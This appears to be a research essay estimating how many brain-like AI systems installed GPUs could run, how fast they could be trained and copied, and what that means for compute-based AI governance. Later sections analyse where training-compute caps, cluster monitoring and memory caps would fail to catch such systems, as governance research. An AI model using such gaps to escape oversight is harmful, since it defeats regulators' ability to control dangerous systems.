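Companies have already installed millions of GPUs, so a challenger doesn't have to wait for a custom chip. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That may be enough to run between a few hundred and tens of millions of brain-like systems at human speed, depending mostly on how much memory each one needs.

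### The installed fleet

New chips can take months to install, so Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would have grown from the 16 million H100 equivalents sold by September 2025 to about 42 million a year later.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit matrices by an H100's. The conversion doesn't account for utilization, and most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

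Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of this computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of that to Google's own TPUs. About 72 percent of all AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

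The owners often rent out their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. Together, the five were using about 38 percent of the 16 million H100 equivalents that may have been running. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and systems that choose which advertisements and posts to show.

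### How many brains the arithmetic allows

One brain equivalent is enough computing power to run one brain-like system at human speed. Counting only arithmetic,

brain equivalents = chips × peak speed × utilization ÷ (P × brain's speed)

Suppose a challenger can use 10 million H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and has a hardware penalty P of 30. The penalty is relative to the incumbent's real speed, which is well below the peak. If the incumbent reaches 40 percent of peak, the challenger's chips could run about 1.3 million brains at 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 130,000 at 10^15. Without this correction for utilization, the figures would be about 3 million and 300,000. The table includes the correction.

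| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | P = 10 | P = 30 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, Carlsmith's low figure | 40 million | 13 million | 4 million |
| 10^14, Byrnes's upper limit | 4 million | 1.3 million | 400,000 |
| 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure | 400,000 | 130,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^17, Carlsmith's high figure | 4,000 | 1,300 | 400 |

These numbers rise in proportion to the size of the fleet. They would be up to 1.6 times higher for the chips running at the end of 2025, and about four times higher for those sold by September 2026.

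### How many brains fit in memory

The brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Storing their strengths at one byte each takes at least 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ten million H100s could hold at most 8,000 brains, about 160 times fewer than the 1.3 million they could run if arithmetic speed were the only limit.

The reason is that a GPU is much faster relative to its memory than a brain is. An average synapse receives a spike once every one to ten seconds, but an H100 can read its entire memory 42 times a second. If each spike requires reading one byte, the 1,250 chips that store a brain could run it at up to 42 times human speed. Eight thousand brains at that speed would do as much thinking as about 340,000 at human speed. Much of the gap disappears if the systems can run faster than people, although 8,000 fast systems can't always replace 340,000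 slower ones.

The rest depends on how much information a brain-like system has to store. Byrnes's and Cannell's estimates of this differ by a factor of 100. The next table uses both estimates, with a brain speed of 10^14 FLOP/s and a penalty of 30.

| Memory per brain | Basis | H100s needed to store it | Brains on 10 million H100s at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | Byrnes's revised limit | 1.25 | 1.3 million |
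| 10 terabytes | Cannell's estimate | 125 | 80,000 |
| 100 terabytes | One byte per synapse, or Cannell's estimate for training | 1,250 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 terabytes | Ten bytes per synapse, to record recent activity | 12,500 | 800 |

The chips' speed is the limit in the first row, and memory is the limit in the others. The two limits are equal when each brain needs about 600 gigabytes. Memory hardly matters if Byrnes is right that a synapse stores only a tiny fraction of a bit on average, but it becomes the limit if every synapse needs its own byte.

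Copies that know the same things could share storage. A company that offers a language model stores the weights once on a group of chips and uses them for many conversations at the same time. One set of brain-like connections could serve dozens of copies in the same way, as long as the connections stay fixed. A copy that learns from its own work needs its own connections, or at least a record of how they differ from the original.

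H100 equivalents are also a poor unit for an algorithm limited by memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic to comply with US export rules. By Epoch AI's figures, the company sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024, which count as only 144,000 H100s. But an H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4 TB/s, both better than an H100. For an algorithm that spends nearly all its time waiting for data, those chips would equal more than a million H100s. A Rubin GPU, by contrast, counts as nearly nine H100s but reads memory only about six or seven times as fast as one. China's share of the useful hardware could therefore be larger than its share of H100 equivalents.

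### How quickly one system could grow up

A brain-like system has to learn before it can perform at a human level, and 10 million GPUs can't necessarily shorten twenty years of learning to an afternoon. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes an influential view that people could almost instantly run a human-level algorithm on every existing chip. That could be nearly true of a system that has already learned.

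The obstacle is the chain of steps that have to happen in order, which sets a limit:

highest speed compared with real time = experience covered by one step ÷ time the chips need for one step

The four IPUs that simulated a patch of cortex took about 4.4 microseconds to simulate each 0.1-millisecond step. A whole brain spread over a thousand or more GPUs would have to exchange signals across a network at every step, so even 20 microseconds per step would be fast. The table shows the shortest time in which a system could go through twenty years of experience.

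| Experience per step | Steps in 20 years | Shortest training at 4.4 microseconds per step | Shortest training at 20 microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 6.3 trillion | 11 months | 4 years |
| 1 millisecond | 630 billion | 32 days | 5 months |
| 10 milliseconds | 63 billion | 3 days | 15 days |
| 100 milliseconds | 6.3 billion | 8 hours | 35 hours |

How long GPUs would take to run the algorithm depends on how precisely it must track the timing of spikes. Even an unlimited number of GPUs might take years if it needs exact timing, but two weeks could be enough if it can work with activity averaged over a hundredth of a second.

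A large company would probably have enough chips to reach these limits. With a brain speed of 10^14 FLOP/s and a penalty of 30, running at 500 times real time takes about 3,800 H100s. With a brain speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, it takes about 38,000. Epoch AI lists a datacenter that had 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months. It helps to have all the chips in one place, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, 250 times as long as the whole step in the last column.

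Some experience also can't go faster than real time. A program can read books, watch recordings and run simulated worlds as fast as the computer allows, but people talk at their own pace, and a dropped cup falls no faster for a fast learner. If a tenth of the twenty years had to involve real people or objects, that part alone would take two years.

Developers could use the remaining chips to train a larger network. Training would involve the same number of steps, with more computation in each, so it might not take much longer. If a network needs one byte per synapse, a site with 300,000 H100s could hold one with 240 times as many connections as a brain. Byrnes considers the argument that if a gaming PC is enough for human-level intelligence, a giant cluster is enough for intelligence far beyond that. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how much a brain-like algorithm would gain from extra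 size.

### Can copies pool what they learn?

Splitting twenty years of experience among twenty copies could also save time. Each copy would learn from a different year of experience, and the results would then be combined. The existing algorithm can combine copies by averaging because every copy starts each step with identical weights and changes them only slightly.

Copies that learn separately for longer can't simply average their weights. Suppose one copy learns to use unit A to recognize cats and unit B to recognize dogs, while another copy learns the reverse. Each copy works well, but in the average, both units respond half to cats and half to dogs.

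The copies could avoid this by merging often. If a brain takes up 1,250 H100s, each chip holds 80 gigabytes of connections. An H100 commonly has a network speed of 50 gigabytes per second, so sending its connections takes 1.6 seconds and averaging them across copies takes about 3.2 seconds. A copy running at 42 times human speed goes through an hour of experience in 86 seconds, so merging once per hour of experience would slow training by only 4 percent. Merging once per minute of experience would make it about three times as slow. Whether once an hour is often enough depends on the learning rule.

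Even frequent merging wouldn't help with lessons that build on one another. A copy that spends its year on algebra won't get far if it needs to know how to count and another copy is still learning that.

Copies could also teach one another as people do, by explaining what they have found or sharing records of their experience, but the copies being taught would still need time to learn.

Copying a finished system is much easier, and is the part of the process that could come close to instant. Over a connection that carries a terabit per second, 100 terabytes takes about 13 minutes to reach another datacenter. A company could train one system for months and then have thousands of equally skilled copies within a day, if it had the chips to run them on, whereas human engineers each have to be educated separately.

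### Getting hold of the chips

Hardly any existing GPUs are idle. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that demand for AI-generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Customers have also reserved much of the capacity not yet built. Anthropic has arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a financing partnership meant to provide OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. For comparison, OpenAI's datacenters had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

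A challenger's developers would therefore have to outbid current GPU users. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour. If a brain-like system needs about 8 chips for its arithmetic, assuming 10^14 FLOP/s and a penalty of 30, an hour of its work costs about $23, and its developers could outbid many current users. If it needs 1,250 chips just to store its connections and runs at human speed, the same hour costs $3,750, which very few jobs would justify. Running at 42 times human speed would cut the cost to about $90 per hour of thought.

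If the system were worth that much, a large part of the fleet could change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus datacenter, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the second. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. So even a direct competitor will rent out a huge cluster if the price is high enough. Google and Meta might be slower to give up the chips that run their ad selection systems, because those systems bring in a lot of money.

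Whoever runs the new algorithm would also need software that works on the chips. Nvidia's chips provide just over two-thirds of the computing power in use, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A program written for Nvidia's CUDA platform could run on much of that with modest changes, but TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would need their own versions. Getting the program to run across thousands of chips is a separate job. Existing software for large clusters is good at moving big, regular blocks of numbers, while a brain-like algorithm might send huge numbers of tiny messages to unpredictable places. A few months seems a reasonable guess for how long a strong team would need, or perhaps weeks if AI systems can write and test most of the code.

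The oldest chips might be the easiest to get. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a chip for leading models about four years after its release, although many of those chips stay in service. An A100 has only about a third of the computing power of an H100, but the larger-memory version has as much memory and reads it about 60 percent as fast. A100s could therefore be good value for a new algorithm limited by memory.

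### A laboratory, a start-up and a hobbyist

The amount of this computing power available for the algorithm would depend on who discovered it. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and half to serve customers, so it could have moved about 870,000 H100 equivalents to a new algorithm without cutting off any users. A start-up could rent 5,000 H100s for about $11 million a month at $3 an hour each. A hobbyist might own five RTX 4090s. The table shows how many systems each could run at human speed, again assuming a brain speed of 10^14 FLOP/s and a penalty of 30 on an H100.

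| Memory per brain | Laboratory, 870,000 H100s | Start-up, 5,000 H100s | Hobbyist, five RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 115,000 | 660 | One, at a fifth of human speed |
| 10 terabytes | 7,000 | 40 | None |
| 100 terabytes | 700 | 4 | None |

The laboratory's greatest advantage may be that it has enough chips to make many attempts, even if most fail. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, it would take 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Even at 12,500 H100s per attempt, the laboratory could run all 29 at the same time on less than half of its research chips. A start-up that ran them one after another, at five months each, would need 12 years. The laboratory would probably run its attempts in several rounds, though, so that it could learn from the early failures. It would also have to stop much of its work on the incumbent, which its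 managers might resist until the evidence was strong.

The start-up could train a system that needs as much memory as Cannell expects, but not one that needs 1,000 terabytes. A cloud company might not have thousands of connected GPUs available at short notice, and may want a commitment of a year or more. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised would pay for 5,000 H100s for about 16 months. If the early results were good, the start-up could use them to raise more money, or sell itself to a laboratory.

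The hobbyist has a chance only if Byrnes is right about memory. Five RTX 4090s hold 120 gigabytes, just enough for his revised limit. Running at a fifth of human speed, they would take a century to complete a twenty-year upbringing. If the cards could reuse each number they fetched from memory often enough to run at full speed, the time would fall to about five years, or about 18 days with Byrnes's extra hundredfold reduction in computation. The cards would also have to exchange data over connections much slower than those in a datacenter.

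If all of that worked, the usable hardware would go well beyond Epoch AI's count, which leaves out gaming cards. Byrnes mentions that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold by January 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. At five cards per system, those alone would be enough for 26,000 systems. Governments could watch the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips, but Byrnes thinks only something like totalitarian surveillance could control an algorithm that runs on a gaming PC.

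## Whether lock-in delays the new method or makes its arrival more sudden

The chip boom could delay a new algorithm, because nearly all the money, software and attention go to the existing method. It also fills datacenters with chips that a successful new algorithm could use. Both effects can apply to the same algorithm, because lock-in matters mostly before anyone has shown that the algorithm works, and the chips matter mostly afterwards.

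### How a technology gets locked in

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of lock-in in 1989, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each purchase also makes that technology more useful to the next buyer, for example because its makers gain experience:

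value of A = a + r × (earlier buyers of A)

value of B = b + r × (earlier buyers of B)

Someone who naturally prefers B will still choose A if A's lead in buyers is greater than (b − a) ÷ r, where a and b are what the technologies would be worth to that person if nobody else used them, and r is the value that each earlier buyer of a technology adds to it. If b − a is 10 and r is 1, that happens once A is more than 10 buyers ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Which technology gains such a lead first depends on chance, so the winner may be the one that would have been worse in the long run.

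The same formula gives the condition for escape. A newcomer with no users wins the next buyer only if

b − a > r × (earlier buyers of A)

If the established technology already has 1,000 buyers, the newcomer has to be better by 1,000 instead of 10. Lock-in is no longer inevitable if the benefits of adoption level off, because a large enough natural advantage can exceed them.

The same logic applies to learning algorithms, except that the benefits multiply instead of adding up. A challenger's compute-equivalent gain has to exceed its hardware penalty multiplied by the incumbent's gains from years of tuning and software. Part of this handicap may already have stopped growing. For example, the hardware penalty for a memory-limited algorithm is slightly smaller on Nvidia's Rubin than on the H100.

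Arthur's model also leaves out something important about GPUs. In the model, buying A does nothing for B, but every company that buys GPUs for the incumbent helps to pay for better chips that a challenger can also use. If each purchase adds q to the challenger's value, the escape condition becomes

b − a > (r − q) × (earlier buyers of A)

The closer q is to r, the weaker the lock-in, however many companies have bought chips.

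### Is costly lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with clearly worse technology. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) examines the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though the Dvorak layout was much faster. They found little good evidence that Dvorak was faster, and a 1956 test for the US government had found no benefit in retraining typists to use it.

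They later argued that a past choice is a real failure only if people could have known at the time that something better was worth the cost of switching. Such cases should be rare, since anyone who stands to profit from a switch has a reason to pay for it. For example, the maker of a better machine can lend it out free or subsidize its first customers.

This argument is strong once a new algorithm has been shown to work. If an algorithm would halve a company's $10 billion annual computing bill, a $500 million chip design would pay for itself in about five weeks. But a company can't calculate what it loses by lacking an algorithm that nobody has found. Whoever finds one may also struggle to keep the profits, because competitors can copy a published idea. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument therefore gives little reassurance that companies will search enough for a better algorithm.

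### Discovery, development and deployment

A poor fit with GPUs makes small experiments more expensive, but cheaper chips have made up for much of that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, about eight years of growth offset a 30-fold penalty, so an experiment with the new method today costs roughly what an experiment with the same number of operations cost in 2018 using a method that fit GPUs well.

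Small tests are affordable. With a penalty of 30, a run of 10^18 operations takes one H100 about 21 hours, which costs $63 at $3 an hour. The boom doesn't always make chips cheaper, and rental prices rose in early 2026, but a 30 percent rise hardly matters for a $63 run.

Lack of interest is probably a bigger obstacle to discovering a new method than the price of chips. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that leading companies won't risk pursuing new methods while larger language models keep giving better results. Genewein and colleagues also expect the field to change methods mainly in response to the current one reaching its limits. If so, the delay will depend more on how long the current method keeps improving than on how badly a new one runs on GPUs.

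The penalty hurts most during development, when researchers have to show that the algorithm still works at larger sizes and need many runs to find good settings. With a penalty of 30, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $630,000. That is too much for most university groups, though a start-up could pay for a few dozen runs.

Once an algorithm has passed that stage, deployment could be quick. A commenter on Knoche's essay thinks companies could scale up a good prototype within a year, citing reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. That technique became a central part of training every leading model during 2025. But it is close to a best case, because it was added to existing models and already ran well on GPUs.

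### What a three-year delay adds

Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Together with the 1.5-fold improvement in what a dollar buys, that makes 3.75-fold a year. If lock-in delays a challenger by three years, the computing power waiting for it grows by a factor of

(1.5 × 2.5)³ ≈ 53

The result depends heavily on the trends continuing. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in Epoch AI's recent count, the factor would be 18. The table shows several other possibilities. Its flat-spending row assumes that the installed stock had been growing 3.75-fold a year and that no chips wear out.

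| What happens during the three years | Growth in computing power useful to the challenger |
|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 53 |
| Both continue, but memory bandwidth lags behind arithmetic as it has in the past | At most about 25 |
| Capacity grows 2.6-fold a year | 18 |
| Both trends continue, but more specialized chips raise the penalty from 30 to 100 | 16 |
| Yearly spending stops growing | 6 |
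| Companies stop buying chips | 1 |

Even flat spending gives a sixfold increase, because each year's purchases add to the stock and newer chips do more for the same money. Specialization would have to raise the penalty from 30 to about 1,600 in three years to cancel the growth, which seems very unlikely for chips that still need fast memory.

The incumbent also improves during those three years. If it becomes three times more efficient each year, a challenger that is 33 times better overall today will be only 1.2 times better by then. That may be too little to justify switching for work the incumbent already does, so the delay makes the challenger less likely to win on cost. A challenger that can do something the incumbent cannot do keeps that advantage, and its arrival is more sudden after a delay because it has far more chips to run on.

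### How sudden would it be?

Byrnes expects an extremely fast transition. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that reaching superintelligence from a method that seems irrelevant will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which fifteen people could do in two years at most. He notes that *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, expects the same step to take millions of person-years. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years, and doesn't rule out that a single training run could make the whole transition.

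He also expects a training run to take about two weeks on something like ten H100s. Once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organizations could therefore train such a system. He thinks there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of systems at human level and human speed.

His main reason is that a brain-like system couldn't get far by imitation. Language models became useful quickly by copying what people write, but it's unclear how far beyond human knowledge copying can take them. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. Byrnes thinks any method good enough to reach human understanding that way could go well past it with more training and little extra research. Most of the difficult work would then be done before anyone outside the field noticed.

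The commenter on his essay who expects a slower transition points out that chess and Go programs took many years to go from the level of ordinary human players to that of the best. The commenter adds that the principles behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet getting them to work this well took years, so a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress.

The commenter also estimates from AlphaZero's training that going from a skilled player, in roughly the top 2 percent, to one far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. How long that step takes depends on how much spare hardware the developers have. If the first skilled system already uses every chip they can get, and their computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, the step will take 2.6 to 4.3 years without better algorithms. If it uses only a three-hundredth of their chips, they can take the step at once. Computing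 power would grow 53-fold during a three-year delay before the discovery, which would be enough for the low end of the 30-to-300-fold range but not for the high end. The commenter expects slower gains than AlphaZero's near the top of the human range, however, so the multiple could be much larger.

Some people conclude that it would be safer to find the algorithm soon, before the world has more chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that this argument is weak if he is right about how little compute the algorithm needs, because the overhang already exists. With 10 million H100s, a brain speed of 10^14 FLOP/s and a penalty of 30, there could be 1.3 million human-speed systems now and about 69 million after another three years of growth. Either number would transform the world. The case for hurrying is strongest if Byrnes is wrong about memory. If each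 system needs 1,000 terabytes, there could be only 800 systems now and about 42,000 in three years, so finding the algorithm early might give people a few years to adapt.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that training can itself create an overhang, because the chips that trained a system become free to run copies of it. This effect is fairly small for a brain-like algorithm. A cluster that completes a twenty-year upbringing in three months runs at 80 times human speed, so it can afterwards do the work of about 80 people. The chips bought for the incumbent method would add far more to the overhang.

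Alexander agrees that a new method could arrive soon and find plenty of chips, but he expects less of a jump. He starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one simple version,

chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (age + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years. He thinks progress will be faster than this because the number of researchers is growing.

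He notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they won't have to do again. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, and then progress at the old rate.

The rule is a weak guide to an algorithm that runs badly on GPUs. Both of Alexander's examples suited the chips of their time very well, so they provide little evidence of how often a method succeeds without that help. He also assumes that good candidates will be available when companies need them, but if a poor fit has kept researchers from testing an idea beyond toy problems, nobody will know that it is a good candidate. His point about scale holds up better despite the penalty. If computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, a 100-fold penalty sets a method back by the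 equivalent of 3.5 years of growth but doesn't rule it out.

### What follows for rules based on training compute

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on the fact that training it takes a huge number of chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set number of operations. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored datacenters, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit less effective. People could keep using existing AI systems.

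Better algorithms gradually undermine such a limit, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett concludes that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous system. He lists new, far more efficient methods among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse.

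The hardware penalty complicates this because it raises the number of chips a run needs but not the number of operations the run performs. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The table compares that threshold with a twenty-year upbringing on H100s, assuming a hardware penalty of 100.

| Estimate of the brain's computation | Operations in training | Above 10^25? | H100s needed to finish in a year |
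|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with his extra factor of 100 | 6.3 × 10^20 | No | 5 |
| Carlsmith's low figure | 6.3 × 10^21 | No | 50 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 6.3 × 10^23 | No | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith's high figure | 6.3 × 10^25 | Yes | 500,000 |

At Carlsmith's central figure, the run stays 16 times below the limit but occupies 5,000 H100s for a year, which an inspector would almost certainly notice. A rule that counted chip-hours would also catch it. A poor fit to GPUs would therefore help regulators, but better code or a custom chip could remove that advantage. No rule about large clusters would work for the case in the top row.

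A cap on memory might also catch a brain-like algorithm. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as a defence against developers who split a large run among many small sites. If Cannell is right that a brain-like system needs 10 terabytes to store its knowledge, holding that much would take about 125 H100s, however few operations the system performed. A cap wouldn't stop a system that fits into the 100 gigabytes Byrnes allows for.

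Barnett's plan also depends on a clear difference between training a system and using it. He notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. With a brain-like algorithm, training in three months would take only about 80 times as many chips as running one copy at human speed. If the system kept learning during use, a rule that permitted use but banned training would make little sense.

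Knoche is more optimistic about rules for training. He thinks controls on large clusters will stay relevant because he expects training a human-level system to take at least a thousand times more compute than a consumer GPU can provide. He is much less sure about controlling use, since a finished system might fit on a consumer GPU. But if chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, even a thousandfold margin in training would disappear in less than five years.

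Restricting research would be harder still. Barnett suggests governments could track the fairly small number of people able to advance leading models and interview them regularly. But a brain-like algorithm could come from someone they weren't tracking, such as a neuroscientist with a few GPUs. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish papers that he sees no point in discussing it.

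A limit on training compute could even speed up the search for a new method. Companies stay with the incumbent method mainly because they can keep scaling it up, and a limit would stop them. The most valuable discovery would then be a method that achieved more below the limit. The limit would still have some use because it would slow the developers who are furthest ahead, but there is reason to expect more interest in challengers once it is in force.

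### Could AI research agents shorten the search?

AI agents could make it possible to try many more ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and costs a lot. If AI could do the research, a company could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

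In mid-2025, Byrnes expected language models to be no more than useful tools in this search, like a programming library or a search engine. That looks less certain now. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements of AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs that a computer can check. A learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, because an agent has to run training experiments first.

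The hardware penalty makes those experiments slower, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them. Suppose each idea takes ten weeks of thinking and programming and one week of experiments. If agents do the thinking and programming ten times faster, the total falls from 11 weeks to 2. With a penalty of 30 and the same number of chips, the experiments take 30 weeks, so the total falls only from 40 weeks to 31. If the agents also write better GPU code and reduce the penalty to 10, the total falls to 11 weeks. Speeding up a challenger's code may therefore be the most valuable thing agents can do for it.

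It's also unclear whether language models can come up with a fundamentally different method. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has suggested that systems trained on human writing may be unable to form really new concepts. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But the new method may not require a new concept. If its parts are already described in separate papers on neuroscience and machine learning, agents that have read all those papers might be well placed to combine the parts.

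Agents could also change who makes the discovery. Byrnes expects a small group to find the algorithm, because the experiments are cheap and the big companies are busy with language models. If the search comes to depend on running thousands of agents and their experiments, the companies with the most chips will have the advantage. Governments could monitor these companies more easily than they could monitor tens of thousands of small groups. But the companies could also run a new algorithm on a large fleet of chips almost as soon as they found it, without raising money or renting GPUs.
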